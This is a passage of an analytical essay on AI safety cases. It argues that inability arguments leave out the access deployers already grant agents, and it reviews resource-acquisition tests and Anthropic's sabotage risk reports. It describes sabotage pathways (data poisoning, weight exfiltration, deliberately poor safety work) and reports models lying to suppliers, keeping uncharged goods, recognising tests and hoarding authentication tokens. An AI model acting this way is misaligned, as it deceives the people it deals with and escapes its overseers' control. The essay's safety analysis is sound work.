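# Access already granted to AI agents, and safety arguments that a model cannot acquire resources

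## The argument that a model cannot acquire resources, and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages, buying things or changing records in a database. The people who put it to work give it the access it needs. A software company gives its coding agent a key to the company's cloud account, and a shopper gives an assistant a card number. The developers who train the underlying models have to explain why those models will not cause a catastrophe. One explanation is that the model is too weak to earn the money, rent the computers or break into the systems that a catastrophe would take. That can be true, but it leaves out the access that people have already given the agent. For example, a user may give a card with a ten-thousand-dollar limit to an agent that could never have earned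 that much.

### Safety cases and the inability argument

Such an explanation, written out in full, would form part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from older industries. Energy, petrochemical and transport firms once showed that their systems were safe by following fixed design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that following rules made firms assess safety thoroughly. With a safety case, a system is considered unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. Nuclear power and aviation now use safety cases routinely.

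Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives set the limit on acceptable risk, which in their example is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model and how. If a safety case mentions a bank login or database password given to the model, the scope is the natural place for it.

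*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments that a developer might use and explains the first three types using the example of a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber could not steal the diamond in any surroundings, for example because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk. In a control argument, the robber could steal it if free, but is in jail. For a model, the jail might be a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or a second model that monitors the first one's output. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but would not. The fourth type, deference, is meant for much more powerful systems and involves humans relying on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and move on to the others as models improved.

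Safety arguments have so far relied mainly on what models are unable to do. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described lack of capability as probably the cleanest argument that the models of the day would not cause a catastrophe. The British government's AI Security Institute points out in its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down.

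The standard procedure starts with a red team, a group that thinks like an adversary. The team lists ways that users, or the model itself, could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model. Testing these strategies directly would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies either. The developer then runs the model on the proxy tasks, and the model has to fail even after serious elicitation, an effort to draw out its best performance. Clymer and colleagues favour eliciting this performance by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of people doing the task. Without fine-tuning, a model might fail because it lacked a good prompt, or a more advanced one might fail on purpose.

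Even then, the developer has to argue that the model will not pick up the missing ability during deployment, and that the red team was about as good at thinking up strategies as real users and the model itself. No red team thinks of everything, so Clymer and colleagues also want a margin of safety, which a developer can demonstrate by showing that the model fails easier versions of the task too. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

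### The acquisition argument, premise by premise

Clymer and colleagues give an example of a proxy task for resources. The unacceptable outcome is that AI systems acquire destructive power on their own. The strategy is that they survive and copy themselves on the internet, at a profit, until they have accumulated significant financial resources. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, using a browser and no human help. A model that cannot open the account is unlikely to get rich by such means. With its premises numbered, the argument runs:

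1. Causing the harm takes resources R: so much money, so much computing power, access to certain systems.
2. The model cannot acquire R.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion does not follow. A person who could never earn a million dollars may have inherited it. To reach the third line from the second, the argument needs a further premise, that the model starts with no R or a negligible amount. No test of the second line can support that premise, because such a test measures what the model can gain, while what it holds at the start depends on other people's decisions. The robber comparison omits the same premise. An infant who cannot walk is no danger to a diamond across the room, but may be a danger to one that someone has already put in the cot.

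An agent can get access or resources in three ways. Granted access is what a developer, deployer or user has deliberately given it. (The deployer is whoever puts a developer's model to work and sets its permissions.) Reachable access is what lies open from where the agent runs, although nobody assigned it to the agent. Acquired resources are what the agent gets by its own efforts, by earning, persuading or breaking in. For example, a coding agent at a small company may have been granted a login for the test database. If an engineer left the password for the live customer database in a settings file in the same folder, that password is reachable. If the agent talks a colleague into opening an administrator's account for it, that account is acquired.

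Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues drew an earlier version of these distinctions in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They define affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has available, such as internet access. A system's absolute capabilities are what it could do given any affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the ones it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it might eventually obtain. "Reachable" therefore covers both the password in the settings file and the account that the agent would have to talk someone into opening. It is useful to test these separately, because copying a string out of a file takes almost no skill, and a model that fails every hacking test can do it. Sharkey and colleagues also make the central point that more affordances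 can increase the potential harm while absolute capabilities stay the same.

So the test needs restating. Write G for what the agent has been granted, H for what lies within its reach, and A for what it could go on to acquire. The acquisition argument shows that A < R. Safety requires

G + H + A(G, H) < R.

A is followed by brackets because what an agent can acquire depends on what it already has. An agent with a budget and a company email address can earn money and persuade people in ways that an agent with neither cannot, so a figure for A measured on an agent that starts with nothing will be too low. The plus signs are also shorthand. Dollars and passwords can't be added on one scale, so R is better thought of as a list of items that would together suffice for the harm. "Less than R" then means that at least one item on the list stays missing, and this has to hold for every such list.

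Invented figures show how much the two tests can differ. Suppose a certain harm takes $100,000 of rented computing, and a model starting from nothing earns $500 in a month of testing. The model falls short by a factor of 200, so the acquisition argument passes. Now suppose a deployer gives the same model a research job and a cloud account with an $80,000 limit, and a shared document contains the login for another team's account with $30,000 available. The agent has access to $110,000 of computing, more than the harm requires, before it has acquired anything.

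Clymer and colleagues define inability more broadly, as being unable to cause a catastrophe in any setting the model could realistically be in. Their example is a model on unmonitored servers with access to substantial computing power. That model already has one of the main resources on the list. An argument that assumes the model starts with no resources therefore doesn't meet their definition of an inability argument.

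A red team can reintroduce the assumption that the model starts with no money because it is supposed to imagine the model unrestricted, for instance with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) published for anyone to run. An unrestricted model may have no money, so a strategy written for it will naturally begin with earning some. But an agent in a company's finance department is heavily restricted and still has permission to use a great deal of money. A developer who tests only an unrestricted model without money covers one realistic setting and leaves out another that is at least as common.

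### Harm inability

A more specialised version of the argument appears in work on scheming, the possibility that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) treats the risk as the product of three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. The paper's "harm inability" argument concerns the third probability. It is the claim that a system that schemes would still be too weak to cause catastrophic harm, even with no control measures in place.

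The general definition of an inability argument does not specify what the model already has at the start. Balesni and colleagues list four assumptions behind any inability argument that rests on capability tests: the developer has thought of all the relevant capabilities, the tests cover them, the tests are realistic enough to predict behaviour in deployment, and elicitation was good enough. A realistic test would presumably give the model the resources and access it would have in deployment, but they do not say so. In a footnote, they warn against arguing that a model is harmless because it lacks some affordance, since a highly autonomous system could gain the affordance without its deployer intending it. The warning is sound, but it concerns what the model might get for itself and does not address the easier case, in which the deployer grants the affordance.

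Balesni and colleagues allow a harm inability argument to be either absolute or limited to a given deployment setting, and a limited argument has to describe the setting. In their hypothetical example, an AI developer wants to use an agent internally to prepare training data for other models. The agent can run code in a sandbox, send requests to other language models, and use the company's code repositories and Slack messaging, but it has no unrestricted internet access. In the feared attack, the agent is preparing data for a model that turns invoices into spreadsheets. It would create a cryptocurrency wallet offline and swap that wallet's address into a small share of the examples, so that the finished model would misdirect a partner company's payments.

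The imagined developer first runs general tests of dangerous capabilities, then simulates this particular deployment and instructs the agent to carry out the attack. The agent succeeds about half the time, so the developer has to give up on harm inability. The agent could poison the data because its job already gave it permission to write training data. It did not need to earn, steal or persuade anyone to give it anything more. If the developer had instead tested whether the agent could amass funds starting with nothing, the result might well have been reassuring. The limited form of harm inability therefore does, in effect, account for granted access whenever the evaluators reproduce the real deployment and its permissions, while the absolute form does not specify what the agent starts with.

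### What deployers hand over

The things people give to agents fall into four rough kinds, and they behave differently once given.

Money is the simplest resource that some AI agents already have. A household assistant that reorders groceries with a saved card can spend it, and so can an advertising agent with a monthly budget. Money runs out, and someone usually gets a statement showing what was spent.

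The agent and any copies of it need computing power to run. A data analyst who lets an agent start cloud machines for a large calculation has given it access to computing power, often without a firm limit.

Credentials and permissions are the passwords, keys and settings that let an agent into systems and determine what it may do there. An agent that tidies a company's customer database needs permission to change records, which generally also lets it ruin them. Unlike money, a password is not used up, and it can be copied.

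Standing to act in someone's name is the least visible of the four. An email assistant that answers from a manager's address has this standing, because recipients act on its messages out of trust in the manager. A travel agent program that accepts terms and conditions on a customer's behalf has it too.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives executing code, initiating financial transactions, opening online accounts and communicating with other systems as examples of permissions. It treats permissions as one of the features of a deployment that influence how severe a loss of control could become. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes permissions from affordances. For example, an agent may have the technical means to reach a social media site and read posts there, but lack permission to publish any. The playbook also notes that an agent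 that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can use this access to gain more, by allocating resources to itself or raising its own privileges.

Stix and colleagues come closest in print to the restated test. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently advanced system has acquired, "through humans or independently", enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them. Only a malfunction or a misaligned aim is then still missing. They distinguish two routes to that state. On the first, people choose to put a capable system in a sensitive place with wide permissions. On the second, the system gets round its limits by itself, and the acquisition argument applies only to this route.

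### Three replies

Defenders of the acquisition argument make good points here, which can be checked against how people deploy agents.

One defence is that the inability argument concerns only the model's capabilities, while the access it is granted belongs to the control argument. If evaluators counted that access, almost anything would qualify as capable of catastrophe. A ten-line script could do terrible damage if connected to the controls of a dam, but nobody would blame the script's capabilities. The developer also could not count the access, because it does not know what each customer will connect. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, describes a division of labour along these lines. Developers shape the model's tendencies, deployment teams bind it to permissions, tools and sessions, and operators and users decide on approvals while it runs.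 On this defence, each party is responsible for its own part, and together they cover the whole problem.

The logic of this defence is hard to fault. Balesni and colleagues class control arguments as inability arguments that take control measures into account, so granted access can be moved from the inability argument to the control argument without losing anything. But somebody has to make the control argument. In Clymer and colleagues' version, the control measures are restrictions set by the developer. A customer who adds a permission expands what the agent can do, and may never have heard of a safety case. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* also warns that careful training may not be enough to make a deployment with broad permissions safe. The defence depends on whether someone has written down what the agent in a given deployment already has access to, and based the control argument on that.

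Others would accept that granted access counts, but answer that it is limited and can be withdrawn. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, under which an account gets only the permissions its task needs, and Stix and colleagues recommend the same for AI systems. A payment card has a spending limit, a key can expire after an hour, and an administrator who sees something odd can revoke the key immediately. There is no such control over stolen money in a hidden account. Granted access may even be the safest kind for an agent to have, because the person who gave it can still restrict it or take it away.

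Clymer and colleagues supply a formula that shows how much this can be worth. Suppose that the developer withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one of them attempting something catastrophic. What matters then is whether an attempt succeeds before any attempt gets caught, and if the attempts are independent, the probability is

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 49 per cent chance of being caught, and the agents' access is withdrawn once they are caught, the total risk is 2 per cent, even if the agents would otherwise keep trying indefinitely. Without the withdrawal, the risk would approach 100 per cent as the attempts continued.

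The argument is weakest where it assumes that failures are independent, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that fails without getting caught may learn something about the controls. Many copies of one model may also misbehave at once, before anyone has time to react, and their small grants of access then add up. Clymer and colleagues also describe a case in which hospitals, electric grids or food suppliers have come to depend on AI systems, so shutting those systems down causes the damage that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Revocation therefore has to be fast, reach every copy of a credential, and be something the deployer can do without causing serious harm.

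The remaining defence is that the resources granted to agents are too small to matter. Clymer and colleagues have in mind catastrophes on the order of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and Buhl and colleagues set the bar higher, at tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody gives an agent resources on that scale. A card with a $10,000 limit falls short of a billion dollars by a factor of a hundred thousand. If G is so small next to R, leaving it out makes little difference, and the acquisition argument is approximately right. A defender can add that in late 2025 Stix and colleagues, who worry about granted access more than most, reported an apparent consensus among experts that the AI capabilities of the time were insufficient for a loss of control.

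The comparison is persuasive for money but much less so for credentials, because the damage a password can do is not tied to what it cost. Stix and colleagues name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as areas where a malfunction could have severe effects, and an agent can work in any of them on a very small budget. In the invoice example, the danger came from write access to a dataset, which would not show up on any account statement. Stix and colleagues also expect commercial pressure to push deployers towards wider permissions and more sensitive uses as agents become more useful. If they are right, somebody would have to recheck the claim "far more than any deployer hands over" every year.

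## Tests of whether a model can gain resources, and what they give it at the start

Premise 2 of the acquisition argument, that the model cannot acquire what the harm requires, rests on tests in which a model tries to make money, open accounts or set up copies of itself. Testers decide what the model starts with, aiming for a clean measurement. It needs at least a computer, it often gets an account or two, and in one test from 2026 it got $5,000. A business that uses the same model will choose differently, so the model's failure in a test applies to the business only if the differences don't matter.

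### The 2023 replication tests

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became the separate organisation METR, ran the best-known early tests in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, examined how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability if it can make money, for instance by freelancing or cybercrime, use the money to get more computing power, install its own weights on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. Kinniment and colleagues did not include escape from the developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still help to limit the risk after somebody had leaked or stolen the weights. They had in mind a model running loose on the internet, with no organisation supplying it with resources.

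The researchers built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. All four could run code on a virtual machine, and three could also browse the web and delegate subtasks to new copies of themselves. A human overseer watched each run and checked any action that would affect the real world before allowing it. Overseers generally intercepted messages to real people, and in some tasks they played the recipient. They also overrode refusals, because the aim was to measure what the agents could do rather than what they were willing to do.

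The 12 tasks ranged from trivial to nearly as hard as replication. In the easy tasks, the agent had to search its files for an email password or list the BBC's most-read stories. In harder ones, it had to set up a Bitcoin wallet, make a phone call, or install an open language model on a rented server. In one of the hardest, it had to phish a university login from a particular student who had agreed to take part.

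For many of these tasks, the agents started with an Amazon cloud account for renting the server, a Twilio account for the phone call, and an email account and a debit card for the phishing. Kinniment and colleagues tested sign-up in some tasks and supplied the credentials in most of the others, because their agents often failed to create accounts with web services such as email providers. If every task had begun with sign-up, most runs would have ended there, and the researchers would have learned little about the later steps. That is sensible test design, but any deployer can also supply credentials in a minute, which removes an obstacle that regularly stopped agents in 2023.

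The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the student and based its email on what it found. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate in the wild. But they had classed the password search as easy for the models of the time. A password in a file is reachable access, so even in 2023 a model could obtain that kind of access while failing nearly everything that involved gaining resources by its own efforts.

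OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports a trial by the same team before the model's release. The agent started with a cloud server to run on, a small amount of money, and an account for sending paid requests to the language model it relied on for reasoning. The team looked at whether it could make more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down, and found it ineffective. The trial therefore tested whether GPT-4 could add to resources it had already been given.

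Kinniment and colleagues warned readers not to rely on their results for long. The tests could not rule out that near-future agents would be able to replicate, and provided little assurance about a next generation of models trained with, say, a hundred times the effective computing power. Further training of the existing models might also produce much more competent agents, even if replication was not the goal. Later results support the warning. In December 2025, the British AI Security Institute reported that success on its self-replication tasks had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The Institute cautioned that these tasks are simpler than real-world conditions, so a high score does not mean that a model could copy itself and keep running outside the laboratory.

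### Claude Opus 4.7 with $5,000, and with a vending machine

In a more recent test, which looked only at earnings, testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 four days of internet access and $5,000, and told it to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers. 80,000 Hours mentions the test while discussing METR's finding that agents are very strong where progress is easy to measure and weak, sometimes surprisingly so, at messy, self-directed work that calls for judgement. Agents do best at "hill-climbing", which means making many small attempts, getting quick feedback on each, and improving.

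The same model, Opus 4.7, makes money in a simulated business. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had an agent run a vending machine, and described this partly as a test of the ability to acquire capital. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the model $500 and one simulated year to increase it. The model looks for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the weekday, season, weather and price. The machine's spot costs $2 a day, and a model that misses the payment for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. Opus 4.7 finished the year with an average of $10,937.

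By September 2026 the best average was GPT-6 Astra's $15,515. In the same month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added scores of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's average.

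Opus 4.7 gained more than $10,000 in simulation from a starting balance of $500, but nothing in four days from one of $5,000. The shorter period explains part of the difference, because the simulated profit averages about $29 a day, or only $114 over four days, and a new business usually earns less than its average at first. The simulation may also be easier than the real world. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the agents the company had put in charge of real vending machines had made a meaningful profit by then, even with regular help from staff, though those were older models.

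The starting positions also differed in more than money. In the simulation, Andon Labs' instructions give the model a name (Charles Paxton), an employer, an email address, a storage address and a vending machine on a San Francisco street. Card payments arrive in its account automatically. An agent given $5,000 and an internet connection has ten times the cash but must first think of a business, find customers and arrange a way for them to pay. The vending machine also produces daily sales figures, the kind of feedback that METR found agents need. In the restated test's terms, a ready-made business probably raised A, what the agent could acquire, much more than another $4,500 would have.

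The tests compare as follows.

| Test | What the model had at the start | What it had to obtain or do | What was simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | A virtual machine; for some tasks a cloud account, a phone-service account, or an email account and debit card | 12 tasks, from finding a password to phishing a login | Replies from real people in some tasks, and in rare cases other actions | Only the easiest tasks completed |
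| GPT-4 system card, 2023 | A cloud server, a little money, a paid account with a language model | More money, copies of itself, greater robustness | None described | Ineffective |
| $5,000 test, reported by 80,000 Hours, 2026 | $5,000 and four days of internet access | As much money as possible | None described | $0 in four runs |
| Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs, September 2026 | $500, a machine and its pitch, storage, an email address, card payments | The highest bank balance after a year | Suppliers, customers, deliveries and the year itself | Best average $15,515 |

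### What the opening balance does to the inference

An agent that starts a test with $5,000 and earns nothing has still controlled $5,000. If some harm costs $4,000, the agent could have paid for it at the start, and the test would have recorded the same failure to earn. Zero earnings also don't show what happened to the money. The agent would have earned nothing whether it spent the full amount on advertising that drew no response or never touched it, though these are very different ways to handle someone else's funds.

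The $5,000 is also large compared with what an agent costs to run. A year of Vending-Bench produces 60 to 100 million output tokens (word fragments) and costs Andon Labs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. At those prices, the $5,000 that Opus 4.7 failed to increase would pay for 48 such years with GPT-6 Sol or six with Astra.

Four runs are also too few to rule out occasional success. A model that earned something in half of its attempts would still earn nothing in four straight attempts about one time in sixteen. This matters if a deployer runs thousands of copies, because even a rare success is then almost certain to happen somewhere.

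The opening balance causes a different problem in the vending test. The score is the agent's final balance, so its earnings are the score minus the $500 it began with. Grok 4.3, an earlier model, lost $465, but its score of $35 looks like a small gain. For most models near the top, subtracting the $500 makes little difference.

Andon Labs also keeps one large expense off the agent's books, the cost of the model itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out the full account for an agent that has to pay its own way. It sustains itself if

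E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry,

where R here stands for the agent's revenue over some period (and not, as in the restated test, for the resources that a harm requires). The costs on the right are for running the model, for outside tools, for servers and storage, for transaction fees, and for failed attempts. Astra would pass in the simulation even if it paid its own $810. The agent in the $5,000 test would fail on any positive cost, and could last only until its money ran out. An agent at work in a company may never face the condition at all, because the company pays the bills whether or not the agent earns anything. A test of self-sufficiency then measures something that the agent doesn't need.

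### What accounts and an identity do to it

Clymer and colleagues propose a proxy task in which a model must open a Mechanical Turk account without human help. Agents in 2023 often failed at this step. Such a failure is informative about an agent that has to sign up for an account itself, but not about one whose user has already logged in.

How much an agent's starting access matters depends on how many steps the harm takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent must do five things to run a copy of itself: find money for a server, pass an identity check to rent it, obtain the weights, install them, and keep the copy running. If it has a 60 per cent chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, it completes all five in about 8 per cent of attempts. If a deployer has already given it a funded cloud account, it can skip the first two steps, and it completes the other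 three in about 22 per cent of attempts. The risk has nearly tripled, though the model is no more capable. If a test starts with a cloud account but its result is meant to describe an escaped model, it overstates the risk, because it leaves out two obstacles that such a model would face.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* also notes that an agent with money still depends on a particular host, or on an account tied to somebody's identity, so whoever shuts down that instance can disable the agent regardless of its balance. This dependence makes revocation easier, but it suggests that an account in a real person's name may be more useful to an agent than money, and companies routinely give agents such accounts.

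An identity also lets an agent bargain, honestly or dishonestly. In one of Andon Labs' runs, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. It falsely told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for. The suppliers were simulated, so nobody lost money, and real wholesalers might be more careful. But such a lie works only if the wholesaler believes the buyer is an operating business, and Andon Labs had given the agent that identity at the start.

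A simulated setting can also distort the result in the other direction. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in November 2026, reported Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending test and recalled details from the paper about it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. Nobody has shown that suspicion caused this caution, but if it did, the low score partly reflects the model's beliefs about its surroundings, and the same model might trade more boldly with a real company's account.

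### What low earnings do show

The designers of these tests could fairly object to much of this. A test of acquisition is supposed to isolate one skill. If testers gave the model everything a generous employer might, they could no longer tell whether it had succeeded through its own ability or because of their help, and they would have to repeat the test for every combination of accounts and budgets. It is better to measure what a model can gain from a known starting point and address what people give it in a separate part of the safety case. Kinniment and colleagues met this requirement for a measurement by fixing and publishing a starting point for each task.

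Low earnings are also evidence about an agent acting alone. An agent that cannot make any profit from $5,000 is unlikely to finance a growing population of copies, whatever its owner gave it at the start. Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index takes 240 projects from online freelance platforms, in fields such as product design, game development and architecture, and compares an agent's work with successful work by human professionals. The agent does not have to find a client, so poor salesmanship cannot explain a failure. Even so, Tech Brew (2025) reported that the best agent had earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, about 1.2 per cent. Those figures are from November 2025 and predate the models that now lead the vending test, so they are weaker evidence about this year's agents.

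I find no fault with this defence as far as it goes, but earning is only one way to acquire things.

In 2026 several agents under test broke into outside systems, which measuring how much they could earn honestly would not have predicted. Low earnings also don't limit what an agent can do with resources it is given for its job. R&D World describes a 2026 experiment in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of unpublished conference papers. The experimenters gave them six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, credits for renting specialised chips, a virtual machine and open web access because they needed these to do the research. The experiment did not test whether the agents could acquire any of these resources themselves.

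Tests of how agents handle money they are already allowed to spend are at an early stage. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests payment decisions with small budgets and simulated sellers that share one wallet. Its published results include one scored run for each configuration and task, and BlockRun, the company that develops the benchmark, also operates the gateway through which the models run. These results are weak evidence of what an agent would do with a company's account.

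## Anthropic's risk reports and permissions set by customers

A test of whether a model can earn money or replicate itself is only one piece of evidence in a developer's case that the model is safe. Anthropic publishes its case in a series of long risk reports, with some passages removed. The first was a practice run in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be very low but "not fully negligible". The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and reached much the same conclusion.

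Anthropic's definition of sabotage assumes that the model has already been given access. Sabotage occurs when a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization" uses them, of its own accord, to exploit or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic decides how much access the model has within the company, but customers decide this for their own deployments, and Anthropic's safety argument depends at several points on their choices.

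### Four claims and eight pathways

Anthropic makes four general claims about Opus 4.6:

1. Models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous "coherent" goals, meaning goals that a model pursues consistently across many situations.
2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in this model.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
4. Its hidden reasoning and long-term planning are too limited for ambitious harmful actions "in the presence of the security and monitoring safeguards".

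The claims about goals concern the model itself, so they would apply wherever it runs. But the claim about planning depends on safeguards Anthropic has built around its own use of the model, and a customer may have nothing similar.

Anthropic also expects that nobody will give Opus 4.6 higher security permissions than a single employee has without adding further safeguards. If a coding agent encountered something that triggered misaligned behaviour partway through a job, Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the agent would already have the means to cause a catastrophe within that session. Both statements put a limit on G, the term in the restated test for the access that people have granted. Anthropic can check them for its own staff's agents by looking at the permissions.

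The company then describes eight pathways by which sabotage could make a later catastrophe more likely. For each, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. It also rates the factors that make the pathway unlikely, including the model's lack of inclination to misbehave.

| Pathway | Frequency and complexity of the actions needed | Lack of inclination | Monitoring and safeguards | Other moderate or strong factors |
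|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across much safety research | High frequency, low complexity | Strong | Weak | None listed |
| Sabotage of a few important pieces of safety research | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate | None listed |
| Hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security defences |
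| Poisoning of later models' training data | Moderate frequency, moderate complexity | Strong | Moderate | None listed |
| Copying weights to an outside server and operating independently | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate | High odds of detection; limited stakes |
| A lasting, unmonitored copy inside Anthropic | Moderate frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Weak | None listed |
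| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | None listed |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High frequency, moderate complexity | Strong | Weak | Limited affordances |

The model's ability to earn money matters mainly in the pathway where it copies its weights to an outside server, because it would then have to pay for computing power or steal it. Anthropic thinks there is a substantial chance that such a copy would shut down for lack of money or because of technical errors, but counts this as only a weak mitigating factor. It gives more weight to its view that an escaped copy could do less catastrophic harm than a model in most of the other pathways, and it worries more about a model that a powerful organisation is using.

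### Other developers and governments

Most of the pathways take place within Anthropic. The company expects a substantial fraction of the total risk to arise there because its staff are likely to give its models many of the most powerful affordances first, and because large amounts of computing power are easiest to reach there. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it depends on how Anthropic's permissions compare with everyone else's.

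For other AI developers, Anthropic relies partly on its terms of service, which forbid customers from using its tools to develop competing frontier models. It rates this factor weak because privacy limits enforcement, though it thinks the terms probably prevent large, long-running deployments for that purpose. Yet Anthropic also expects major technology companies, in some cases including other frontier developers, to use Opus 4.6 substantially.

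In the government pathway, the model would slant the information and ideas that reach important officials. Anthropic thinks governments account for a large majority of the risk outside AI developers. The table lists "limited affordances" as a mitigating factor for this pathway, and the text calls it "restricted affordances" and rates it moderate. Anthropic reasons that typical major governments would use its models in more limited ways than Anthropic does. Governments, particularly legislatures and other high-level bodies, are generally slow to adopt new technology, and AI models do not have a public reputation for being highly reliable. Officials are therefore unlikely to rely on a model enough for it to shape their views.

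These generalisations are sensible and fit the pathway, because a model that had to influence key decisions through many separate conversations would need wide adoption, and slow adoption is an obstacle to that. But a typical government's caution offers little reassurance about the least cautious one. The argument from reputation also weakens as models improve, because officials will trust a reliable model with more permissions, and the risk would then rise with both its capability and its permissions.

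Anthropic gives almost the same account of monitoring for other developers and for governments. It can monitor third parties much less than itself, but it thinks the people operating the model would have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards catastrophe. It rates this factor moderate at other developers and weak in governments, and does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a slanted briefing, which can pass for an honest opinion, is harder to notice than sabotaged code, which may fail a test.

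No pathway deals with a bank, a hospital or an electricity company. Anthropic claims only that these pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and mitigations, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. An electricity company that lets an agent change settings on its network might have similar risk factors, but it would have similar mitigations only if it had built its own.

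### What Anthropic can know about a customer's permissions

Anthropic acknowledges that it knows less about exactly how others use its models than about its own use, and that its automatic monitors do not cover external deployments. It has no monitoring aimed at sabotage by models that customers run, apart from ordinary reports by users and outside researchers in the form of thumbs-down clicks, emails and social media posts. Anthropic also acknowledges that its limited view of government use makes it harder to test a model in realistic government settings before release.

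Such reports reveal some harms better than others. If an agent wiped a customer's database, the customer would probably complain, and Anthropic argues that it would hear about a significant fraction of the most consequential incidents this way. An official who received subtly misleading summaries for six months might not notice anything to complain about. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that customers have set appropriate permissions, since a company whose agent has far too much access will usually notice nothing until the agent misuses it.

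A developer could in principle get more direct evidence by counting how many agents have a tool for sending payments or changing records, since a request to a model often lists the tools that the agent can call. But the list may not show how much access each tool gives. A tool called "run query" may connect to a read-only copy of one table or to an administrator's account for the entire database, and the request can look identical in both cases. The customer's access settings would show which it is.

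A customer's permissions can also change much faster than a model. Within a minute, an administrator can give a read-only account permission to delete records, without telling Anthropic. Anthropic's argument rests on 13 claims, and alongside them the company does list circumstances that would cast doubt on its assessment. It can measure several of these itself, such as a new model having at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Only one of the 13 claims concerns how heavily an outside customer relies on the model. It is that no major world government depends on a Claude model in a way that would let the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions.

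That claim would come into doubt if Anthropic gained "credible evidence" of such use. The condition covers any system built on a language model, including a competitor's, in a government where Claude is deployed. But Anthropic describes its view of government use as limited, so the assessment could still look valid months after a government began such use.

An agent may also end up with more access than the customer's written permissions show. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.6 had shown "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use. These tokens work like temporary passwords. If a model sometimes collects them to finish a task, even a full list of what the customer granted would omit some of the access the model can get.

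### METR's review

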